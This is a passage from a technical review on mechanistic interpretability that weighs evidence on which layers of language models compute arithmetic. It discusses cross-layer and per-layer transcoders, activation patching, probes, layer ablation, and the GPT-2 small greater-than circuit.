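The 31 common features affect the answers. Govindan and colleagues replaced each activation n with −2(n + 1), which reverses and amplifies it. For questions about 2020, the F1 score, which measures how well the answers match the expected ones, fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Doing the same to 31 arbitrary features lowered it only to 0.74. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the intervention did not lower Gemma 2 2B's score, which went from 0.26 to 0.31. The equivalent intervention on Qwen3-4B lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.31. So features with plainly numerical labels were apparently unnecessary for word problems in one model, while in the other they, or something entangled with them, mattered, and counting features by label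 would not show this difference.

### One persistent feature, seven nodes or one

Suppose the MLP at layer 5 of a 12-layer model writes a feature for "this is a sum", and the MLPs at layers 6 through 11 each write it again. A researcher who trains a separate transcoder for each layer will find the feature seven times, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it once, at layer 5.

| Layers | Nodes with per-layer transcoders | Nodes with a CLT |
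|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 1 |
| 8–11 (upper third) | 4 | 0 |

With per-layer transcoders, more than half of the nodes are in the upper third, and with a CLT none are.

The effect gets worse with many features. If one new mathematical feature arises at each of 12 layers and all of them persist to the end, per-layer transcoders will find one feature at layer 0, two at layer 1, and so on up to twelve at layer 11. Of these 78 nodes, 42 (54%) are in the upper third of the layers. A CLT that merged the repeats perfectly would find 12 nodes, with a third of them in the upper third. We would therefore expect counts from per-layer dictionaries to rise even if features arose evenly across the layers, provided the features persist.

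Autoencoders trained on the residual stream can pick up a feature at later layers even if those layers don't write it again. This could make autoencoders favour high layers still more. Govindan and colleagues saw something similar when they traced a question about the winners of the Basketball Bundesliga in 2022 and 2024 with autoencoders instead of transcoders. The resulting circuit had many of the same time-related features in the higher layers but lacked nodes at layers 4 to 7, where the transcoders had shown most of the common ones. Using only autoencoders would therefore have placed the year features higher in the model. But they tested only one question this way, and they call the comparison limited. They also changed the tracing method along with the dictionary, so either change could explain the difference.

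Another option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers together to find features that span them. According to *fmxcoders*, which proposes a modified design, standard crosscoders spread their decoder weights evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. Many of these features respond to surface patterns, such as digits. A count based on decoder weights would therefore include digit detectors as mathematical features spread across all the layers, even though each depends on only one or two.

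### Why a CLT may place a feature too low

Merging repeated features helps if later layers only repeat what an earlier one wrote, but it hides a step if a later layer computes something new. In *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that the way CLTs are trained rewards this mistake. They call a circuit unfaithful if it produces the right outputs through steps the model does not take.

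Their main demonstration is a two-layer model that they built by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The single neuron in layer 1 combines them:

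i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The layer 1 neuron is 1 only if both pairs differ. This relation therefore arises only at layer 1, and removing the neuron destroys the answer.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features at layer 1. Eight features at layer 0 worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into layer 1's output. Per-layer transcoders reconstructed the model equally well and did have a feature at layer 1 that read the intermediate results. Counting the CLT's features would therefore suggest that the model does all its logic in layer 0.

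The training penalty explains why. Each active feature adds a penalty of tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), up to a constant, where ‖d‖ is the joined length of its decoder vectors. The penalty is applied once to this joined length, not separately for each layer the feature writes to. If c · a = 1 and each decoder vector has length 1, a feature that writes to four layers has a joined decoder of length √4 = 2, so its penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four features that write to one layer each have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05. Once a feature is active at a low layer, letting it write to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty, whereas a new feature at a higher layer adds a full penalty of its own.

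The same shortcut is possible in addition. There are ten ordered pairs of final digits whose sum ends in 5, such as 6 and 9. Ten low-layer features, one for each pair, could write "the sum ends in 5" directly into the output of a higher MLP, and the dictionary would need no separate feature for the sum. Only one of the ten would be active on any problem, so the total penalty would be small. The CLT trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku does have features for properties of a sum, so the shortcut isn't inevitable, but it could still lower the count of such features.

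The evidence for the effect is less direct in trained language models. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, adjusting both to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly too, so joint training alone does not explain the imbalance.

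For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing dictionaries and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from features at layers 0 and 1. Some of this contrast would appear even if the CLT were faithful, because the calculation counts a feature's entire output at the layer where the feature reads, including what it writes twenty layers later.

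A more telling example is a feature the CLT lacked. When Gemma-2-2B completes the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell", per-layer transcoders show features at layers 22 and 25 that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model rank "selling" above "sell", and a similar change occurred on a licence that Lange and colleagues made up. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's circuit. At least for this behaviour, a CLT count would have missed a feature in the last third of the layers that seems to be real.

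Readers of the post objected that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective makes such misses systematic, and that they were working on more cases. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than +1 and −1. That test would be useful because a lookup table for 16 inputs need not match the original model on a seventeenth. Lange and colleagues concede that a lookup table may be impractical with realistic numbers of inputs, and that the CLT could be right about Gemma and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders can go wrong even in simple cases. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describes a toy problem in which a transcoder can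 diverge from a one-layer model that computes absolute values with two neurons per input.

Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of the separate decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors first. One reader had already tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. In the example above, the separate lengths add up to 4, so the penalty for the feature that writes to four layers rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features. The change matters only for weak activations, where tanh is almost linear. With c · a = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 for four separate features.

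An experimenter can test which description fits a given feature by cutting the link between the layers, so that the later layer no longer receives the earlier one's output. The behaviour should survive if both layers were reinforcing the same feature, and fail if the later layer was building something new from the earlier result.

### Features that match single neurons

Because dictionaries disagree, it would help to know which of their features correspond to something in the model itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare transcoder features with the model's own neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 open-source transcoders, neuron features are much more common in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they account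 for almost none of the feature activations in early layers and more than half from about the middle onwards. The trend is weaker in Qwen 3 4B.

The share of neuron features also depends on whether one counts dictionary entries or activations. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 5.9% (1B model) to 37.1% (27B model) of the dictionary, but they account for 58% to 83% of activations because each is active so often. If the features that matter for mathematics are mostly neuron features, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for addition in one model, counting distinct dictionary entries will understate their importance in the late layers.

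Neuron features are also the most likely to reappear when someone retrains the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, on layer 22 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million, only about 22,000 had a match, roughly 2%, and just under half of those were neuron features. Most of the extra features in the larger dictionary therefore appeared in only one run.

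The number of mathematical features could still be similar across runs even if the features themselves differ, but the researcher has to repeat the count on a second dictionary to find out. Repeating it is probably most important in the lower layers, where few features match a neuron. That is an extrapolation, because the comparison covered only one layer and mainly one type of transcoder. In another type, a substantial number of features recurred without matching any neuron.

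How common neuron features are depends partly on how the transcoder is initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized one transcoder's features to the directions that the neurons read, instead of at random, the share of features that read in a direction similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, using a looser similarity threshold of 0.5. Low shares in early layers may therefore reflect training as well as the model. But they also suggest that early neurons may respond to more unrelated concepts, which would make those neurons less useful as features.

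They also looked at two CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect what the model computes, which fits the argument of Lange and colleagues. Another possible explanation is that neurons in several layers build one feature together, in which case the CLT feature that represents it need not resemble any one of them. The correlation is a good reason to check features that rely heavily on writing to later layers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

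### How a shared budget moves features between layers

A dictionary can also shift the count through its sparsity budget, the number of features that may be active on each token. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared ways of distributing this budget in CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. In one version, every layer keeps its 10 strongest features, for a total of 360. In their own version, the features of all layers compete for the 360 places. Each feature's score is

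score = max(z, 0) · ‖d‖

where z is its activation before selection and ‖d‖ is the same joined length as in the penalty.

The number of active features per token varies widely between layers. Counting layers from 0 (Zhuo and colleagues count from 1), most of layers 9 to 21 have 12 to 14, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 15. The number then falls to 0.90 at layer 35, the last. In a CLT trained with the usual penalty, which also lets the distribution vary, the number peaked at the same layer but ranged more widely, from 1.35 to 28.49.

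Across layers 4 to 26, layers that the fixed-budget version reconstructed badly generally got more features when the budget could shift between layers, with a correlation of 0.85. Difficulty of reconstruction has no particular connection with mathematics, so a higher number of mathematical features around layer 15 could simply mean that the dictionary has more features of every kind there.

Outside that range, the effect described by Lange and colleagues seems to influence the counts. Layer 2 has 13.8 active features even though the early layers are easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the low penalty for writing upwards from an early layer. The score is also higher for features that write to more layers. With decoder vectors of equal length, a feature at layer 0 that writes to all 36 layers scores six times as high as an equally active one that writes to a single layer.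 Features from earlier layers also produce part of the last layers' output, so the last layers need fewer features of their own.

This reallocation improves the dictionary overall, reducing unexplained variance from 27.64% to 27.07%. The first 27 of the 36 layers improve, but the last nine, which make up most of the upper third, get worse. A researcher who picks the dictionary with the better average therefore gets a slightly worse description of the layers that matter most to the hypothesis of late localisation.

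A raw count of mathematical features from this dictionary would be badly skewed because the number of active features differs between layers. Even if every active feature at the last layer concerned mathematics, there would be only 0.9 of them per token, fewer than layer 15 would have if just one in ten of its active features did. Dividing by the number of active features at each layer corrects for this difference, but it cannot recover an upper-layer feature whose computation the CLT has assigned to a lower layer.

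## Whole-layer interventions and intermediate results that can be read but are not used

Researchers can also test where a model does arithmetic by altering the entire output of an MLP, an attention module or a layer. This method doesn't use a dictionary, so the result doesn't depend on how a dictionary assigns features to layers. But these components do many things besides arithmetic, so researchers need a comparison in which arithmetic is the most likely explanation for the effect.

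### Patching modules in GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan's *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) is an early and careful example. They mainly studied GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, on questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?"

They took two questions that differed only in their operands, ran the model on the first, and stored the output of every MLP and attention module. Then they ran the second question repeatedly, each time replacing one module's output at one token position with the stored value. If the module matters, probability should move from r′, the result of the second question, to r, the result of the first. They measured this shift as the indirect effect:

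IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose that r is 32 and r′ is 41, and that replacing one MLP's output raises the probability of 32 from 1% to 5% and lowers that of 41 from 60% to 40%. The first term is 4 and the second is 0.5, so the indirect effect is 2.25. The formula gives a lot of weight to answers that started out improbable, but Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions using differences in log probability.

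The largest effects came from the first layer's MLP at the operand tokens, from attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and from the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. This suggests that the early layers process the operands, attention carries them to the last token, and later MLPs produce the result.

A late MLP could also have a large effect just because it passes on the operands. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Replacing the output of a module that carries only the result should change nothing, while a module that carries operands should still have an effect.

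In GPT-J, the last-token MLPs in the upper half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, when the results differed and 4.4% when they were the same. In Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, the share was 33% to 44% when the results differed and 5% to 8% when they were the same.

At the last token, the most influential MLPs in GPT-J were layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and layers 14 to 18 when they were the same. The attention profile barely changed, peaking at layer 13 in both cases. GPT-J therefore seems to turn operands into results around layers 14 to 20 of 28.

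The late MLPs matter less on other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 dimensions of the layer 19 MLP's output by their effect on each task. The top 400 for arithmetic with digits shared half their dimensions with the top 400 for arithmetic with number words, 22% with the top 400 for number retrieval, and about 10% with the top 400 for factual recall, which is the overlap expected by chance.

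Training can also make the late MLPs more important. On three-operand questions, Pythia 2.8B without fine-tuning showed large effects only at the operand tokens and in the very last layer at the last token. After fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 40%, the upper-half MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, and a group of influential MLPs appeared in the middle-to-late layers.

This is good evidence that MLPs above the middle carry information about the result, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis that mathematical features are concentrated in the last third of the layers. Layers 19 and 20 are roughly where the last third of GPT-J begins, and the sum could have arisen a few layers lower, because an MLP that only amplified a sum already present in the residual stream would also pass the same-result test. Finding out whether the MLPs compute the sum or only amplify it requires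 looking inside them, as the work on individual arithmetic neurons does.

### How long the operands can stay apart

Another approach is to measure how much of the model can be removed before it can no longer do addition. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) introduces two techniques for this.

Context-aware mean ablation takes the vector at each token position after a chosen number of layers and replaces it with the average vector at that position across many problems with the same token there. In "36+59+21=", the vector at "59" becomes the average across problems that have 59 as their second number. It can still represent that 59 is the second of three numbers to be added, but it contains no information about 36 or 21. The vector at the "=" sign becomes the same for every problem.

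Attention-based peeking restricts which earlier tokens a position may attend to in a given layer. Mamidanna and colleagues always let each position attend to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking attention to that marker ruined the model's performance.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on sums of three numbers, each at most 100. Applying the averaging to layers 0 to 14 caused little loss in performance, but extending it to layer 15 made the model fail. After layer 14, only the last token needed to attend to other tokens, and only in layers 15 and 16. In layers 17 to 31, it needed no further information from them. This stripped-down model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right.

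In the stripped-down model, no token has information about more than one operand before layer 15. A feature for a relation between operands, such as a digit pair or the last digit of a sum, therefore can't function before that layer, though a feature for a single operand can. The early layers still contribute, because cruder replacements all reduced the score to zero. One copied each token's initial embedding to layer 15, and another ran the early layers but let each token attend only to itself and the starting marker.

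The experiment shows that the model can add without combining the numbers early, but the full model might still do so. To test this, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token in the full model from attending to the others, one layer at a time. Blocking attention at layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it at layer 16 hurt all but two. Blocking it at layer 13 hurt tasks of the form A−B−C and A−B+C, yet the stripped-down model, which moves nothing between tokens at layer 13, scored 99.5% on A−B−C. The full model therefore seems to use an earlier transfer between tokens that it doesn't need.

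Very few attention heads are needed to move information between tokens. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 left the stripped-down model with 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums. Three of the five remaining heads each attend mainly to a different operand.

The arithmetic probably happens soon afterwards. With early decoding, the correct answer was among the three most likely tokens from about layer 24. Using probes on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Yan could read the value of a sum almost perfectly by layer 19. These results suggest that the arithmetic happens between roughly layers 15 and 24, a range that starts well before the last third of the layers and ends within it. Mamidanna and colleagues say that computation happens "very late", by which they mean in the upper half of the layers.

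The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On sums of two numbers, the same arrangement of layers preserved 85.4% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers and 77.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On multiplication, it preserved 71.0% and 50.3%. In GPT-J, the best arrangement used averaging in layers 0 to 8 and transfers in layers 9 to 16, but preserved only 64.7% of correct answers on addition. Those transfer layers overlap with layers 11 to 18, where Stolfo and colleagues found that attention mattered most. Both techniques require a tokenizer that gives each number a single token, which excludes the Qwen and Gemma models.

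The stripped-down model's performance also depends on how the problem is presented. In Llama-3-8B, it handled the wording "The sum of 36 and 59 is" perfectly. It preserved only 0.5% of the correct answers when the same addition was about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% when it was in a short Python program. Understanding a story or a program presumably requires tokens to exchange information before layer 15. The layers a model needs for a word problem can therefore differ from the layers in which it adds.

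### Early recognition, late answers and a stage in the middle

The correct answer often becomes readable in later layers than those where interventions locate the computation behind it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* applies early decoding to GPT-NeoX-20B, whose 44 layers the paper numbers from 1. Number tokens begin to gain probability around layer 9, which may mean that the model has detected a numerical task. For larger sums, such as 306+136, the correct answer rises in the predictions only around layers 35 to 40, and a number becomes the top prediction only in the last layer. For sums below 100, the correct answer can appear as early as layer 26 and usually ranks first by layers 32 to 34.

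The paper suggests that harder sums may use a different mechanism. A simpler possible explanation for at least part of the delay is that the averages include the problems GPT-NeoX-20B gets wrong. It gets 97% of the small sums right but only 79% of the large ones.

In the same paper, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann also replaced the output of single attention modules at the last token with the output from a prompt that had a different operand or operator. The results suggested that attention brings in the inputs at layers 12 to 19. At layer 14, inserting the output for a minus sign lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. But early decoding didn't reliably show a plus sign until layer 37, so a researcher relying only on that readout would have placed the operator's arrival about twenty layers too high.

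Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that an important stage of processing happens in the middle layers. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. In one test, they trained probes on what each layer adds to the residual stream, using patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", and tested them on the same patterns in entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the individual words were harder to identify.

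They also skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on word problems from GSM8K. For a skipped layer s and a later layer l, they measured

D(s, l) = ‖Δ(l) − Δ̃(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖

where Δ(l) is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream and Δ̃(l) is what it adds after the intervention. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. D measures how much later layers change, though, and a large change need not produce a wrong answer.

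Zhang and colleagues removed attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, ranking them by whether their activity appeared to combine information or preserve it. GSM8K accuracy fell most when they removed the combining heads first and least when they removed the preserving heads first. Because the combining heads are concentrated in the middle layers, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a head's type from that of its depth. A control that removes random heads from the same layers would help.

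These findings are compatible with the late answers in GPT-NeoX-20B. Early decoding detects when a particular token becomes likely, while D measures how much later computation depends on a layer. A model could determine what a problem requires in its middle layers and raise the answer's score only in its last layers. The tasks also differ, since word problems require reading and planning as well as arithmetic.

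### Removing one layer at a time

Layer skipping is the coarsest of these interventions, and language models generally still perform well under it. Csordás and colleagues cite one study that found models sensitive to skipping early and late layers but not middle ones.

Mathematical performance seems to depend unusually heavily on certain individual layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that zeroing certain single layers of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B lowered performance on mathematical benchmarks by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%. This difference makes it unlikely that the critical layers are simply needed for every task.

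But the critical layers could still matter for long answers in general, because a model that writes out a solution in ten steps has to get every step right. If removing a layer lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 80%, the chance of a flawless solution falls from 90% to 11%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) addresses this possibility with 200 arithmetic problems that require no written solution. Removing single layers near the middle still substantially reduced accuracy. When the models did write out solutions, removing mid-depth layers from Llama or deeper ones from Qwen made mistakes in simple calculations frequent.

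Removing layers affects results on other benchmarks differently. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy never fell by more than about 6 percentage points, and the drops were spread across early and middle layers. Multiple choice may hide some of the damage because a model can pick the right option without completing the calculation.

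*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped layers in a vision-language model, measured the error rate on GSM8K and the harder benchmark MATH500, and located most of the reasoning in the late layers. Zhang and colleagues also skipped layers and used GSM8K, but they studied different models and measured the disturbance to later layers. The difference in measures may explain why the results seem to disagree. A late layer has few layers after it to disturb, and those few may be unable to repair an error it introduces.

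Of these tests, the one on 200 arithmetic problems gives the most direct evidence of where models add. The results point to layers around the middle, which roughly matches the transfers at layers 15 and 16 in Llama-3-8B. However, skipping a layer removes both its attention and its MLP, so a drop in performance could mean that the operands never reached the last token.

### A visible intermediate result in Llama 3.2-3B

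A model may need an intermediate result to solve a problem with two operations. To evaluate 2+3×3, for example, a person first works out 9 and then adds 2. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for such results in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. They created 8,547 expressions with three single-digit operands and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

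Early decoding revealed the intermediate result for 2,799 of these prompts (63.6%). The result first appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19, and always after an MLP rather than after attention. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that the model evaluates the first operation in the upper half of its layers.

They then set the output of attention to zero in one layer at a time. Zeroing it at layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong. The error rate was 42.2% at layer 1, 21.1% at layer 5, and 24.2% at layer 7. Zeroing it in layers above 19 had little effect. The layers that showed the intermediate result were therefore mostly different from those where zeroing attention caused the most errors.

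*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removes single layers and tests the model on tasks that include summarising text. It mostly leaves layer 0 out of these removals because the results without it are so poor. Attention at layer 0 probably does something that every later layer depends on, such as registering which symbols are next to each other. Poor arithmetic after removing layer 0 therefore doesn't show that the model evaluates 3×3 there.

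When Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the problem-specific output of layers 0 to 14 in Llama-3-8B with averages, accuracy on sums of three numbers barely fell. The averages kept general information, such as the positions of the operators, which setting attention to zero also removes. The models and problems differ, but the contrast suggests that the damage at layer 0 came from losing the structure of the expression rather than a product.

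The small effect above layer 19 also doesn't show that the upper layers do no arithmetic, because Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues ablated only attention. If the operands have already reached the last token, removing attention would change little even if the MLPs were still computing the answer. The intermediate result became visible only after MLPs, which the ablation left in place.

Ablating attention in certain layers made the intermediate result visible less often, so attention has some influence on it. The paper's text lists layers 5, 11 and 19 as the most important, but a figure caption lists 9, 13 and 19.

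It is still unknown whether the model uses the 9 that early decoding reveals. In 36.4% of the prompts, the model answered correctly although no intermediate result appeared. Either it solved those problems another way, or the intermediate result was present in a form that early decoding misses. A direct test, which Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did not run, would replace the representation of 9 in "2+3×3=" with one for 12 and check whether the answer changes from 11 to 14.

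Linear probes could predict the intermediate result with high accuracy from just after layer 0, about 16 layers lower than where early decoding places it. But the task is easy for a probe when the operands range only from 1 to 9. If the first operation is a sum, the result is a linear function of the operands, so a linear probe can predict it wherever it can read both of their values.

Even a product is nearly linear over this range. Write the two digits as 5+u and 5+v, where u and v are their distances from the average. The product is

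(5 + u)(5 + v) = 25 + 5u + 5v + uv

and only the term uv requires any multiplication. If all digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely and the two are independent, uv accounts for about 12% of the variance. A probe that knew both digits and could not multiply would therefore still explain 88% of it. The expressions in the experiment don't meet these conditions exactly, but a high score just above layer 0 is weak evidence that the model has already multiplied.

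A probe can also miss a result that is present in the residual stream. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared several probes for predicting the model's next result from the residual stream. A plain linear probe did poorly, while a logistic probe and a small neural network reached about 92% accuracy in the top layers.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two common safeguards. One is a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels for words. If it succeeds, its success on the real task may also come from memorising words. The other is to remove the direction the probe found and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

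### A known formula that the model appeared to follow

The transformers that Darade and Thorat trained to find the digit at position D of a number N in base B allow a cleaner test, because a formula specifies what the intermediate results should be. With positions counted from 0 on the right, the formula is:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder after division. Take N = 255, B = 7 and D = 1:

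1. Raise the base to the power D: 7¹ = 7.
2. Divide: 255 / 7 ≈ 36.43.
3. Round down: 36.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 7: 36 = 5 × 7 + 1, so the answer is 1.

As a check, 255 = 5 × 49 + 1 × 7 + 3, which is 513 in base 7, so the middle digit is 1.

Three 10-layer models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B not seen in training. Linear probes found every step of the formula. At the token for D, the power B^D was perfectly readable at layer 0, and the quotient was most readable at layer 2, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.96. The answer was most readable at layer 9, at the position that produces its second digit. This order matches the formula and is consistent with the model dividing early and taking the remainder at the end, but the probes alone don't show that the model uses these values.

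Darade and Thorat checked whether the probes could have succeeded without the model's activations. A linear formula in N, B and D alone reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the activations make it easier to read. But much of this improvement was already present in untrained models with random weights, where the intermediate results were substantially readable, in some cases almost as readable as after training. Training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap for the quotient. High readability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to compute something.

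They next blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D in some layers. Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, while blocking layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73.08%. Accuracy was 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked, 91.04% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, and 35.06% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The output positions therefore rely mostly on information they get from this token in the early layers. Since the quotient is fairly readable even in those layers, this result alone doesn't show what that information is.

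To find out, Darade and Thorat patched the connection from the token for D to the output positions. In every layer, they replaced the vectors that the output positions' attention reads from that token with those from a donor prompt, leaving the token's own residual stream unchanged. Each donor prompt differed from the original in exactly one of N, B and D.

The table applies this design to the example above. The third column gives the answer the model should produce if the connection carried the donor's rounded quotient and the output positions then took the remainder using the original base of 7. The last column gives the measured outcome across the test problems.

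| Donor prompt | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Expected answer if the quotient is passed on | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| N changed to 300 | 42 | 0 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| B changed to 8 | 31 | 3 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| D changed to 2 | 5 | 5 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

If the connection carried the quotient, changing N or B should have changed the answer in many cases. It never did, so the output positions take only the value of D from this token.

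Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases when D differed (43 to 81% across the three models). So most of the control over D passes through that layer, but other layers contribute.

The quotient might still reach the output by some other path. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. The sets they found contained about a fifth of the candidate connections and kept accuracy at 93.40%. In all three models, information about N, B and D travelled to the output positions mostly along separate paths and came together there. Such a search can miss alternative paths, but of the 18 links between positions found in any of the models, 17 appeared in all three.

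This resembles the stripped-down Llama-3-8B, where the operands also stay separate until they reach the last token. However, the digit models are small and trained on a single task, so they don't show how often large language models contain intermediate results that can be read but are not used.

The experiments rule out the quotient at the token for D as the source of the answer, but Darade and Thorat do not claim that the model never divides. The output positions could compute the whole formula themselves once they have N, B and D. Nobody has yet analyzed that part of the computation in detail, and the experiments do not show in which of the ten layers the output positions work out the answer.

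## "Greater than" in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small probably provides the best evidence that a mathematical relation sits in the upper layers. Three groups have studied how this 12-layer model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. The first group patched whole attention heads and MLPs, the second replaced one MLP with a transcoder, and the third described the model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). All three found the relation in the upper layers, but the first group's evidence is much stronger than the third's.

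### The circuit and how path patching found it

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated 10,000 sentences of this form. They used only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so that the answer is always a single two-digit token. Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of completion y, they measured

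probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

This score is 100% if all the probability is on valid years and −100% if it is all on invalid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would score even higher, so a second measure, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), tests how sharply the probabilities rise around the start year. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure, whereas that model would score zero for nearly every start year.

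Path patching changes what a component sends along one chosen path, whereas ordinary patching changes what it sends to everything above it. For example, the experimenter can alter what the MLP of layer 10 (MLP 10) adds directly to the output scores while MLP 11 still receives the original signal. Hanna and colleagues took the replacement values from the same sentence with the start year changed to end in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, and the model makes mistakes.

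Hanna and colleagues began at the output, patching the direct path from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the logits. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 1 of layer 9. These MLPs use the start year at the last token, so attention has to bring it there. Working back from MLP 11, they found that MLP 9 relies on the same layer 9 head, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend to the start year, and early decoding of their output shows that they promote the start year itself. The heads therefore supply the start year, and the MLPs perform the comparison.

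To test the circuit as a whole, they let the real start year act only through these components and gave the rest of the model the year ending in 01. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they instead gave the circuit the 01 year and the rest of the model the real one, the difference fell to −36.6%. Part of that fall comes from using 01 as the replacement, because the patched components then raise the probability of years after 01, many of which are too early.

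The four MLPs have different jobs:

| MLP | Loss of performance when its direct path to the logits is patched | Loss when its paths through later MLPs are patched | What its output does to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Affects mainly the start year itself |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Promotes years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Promotes years after the start year |
| 11 | Not given separately | None possible | Promotes roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

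Layers 8 to 11 are the last third of GPT-2 small, and the outputs that distinguish later years from earlier ones come from layers 9 to 11. This is causal evidence, gathered from every component, that the model computes "greater than" in its upper layers.

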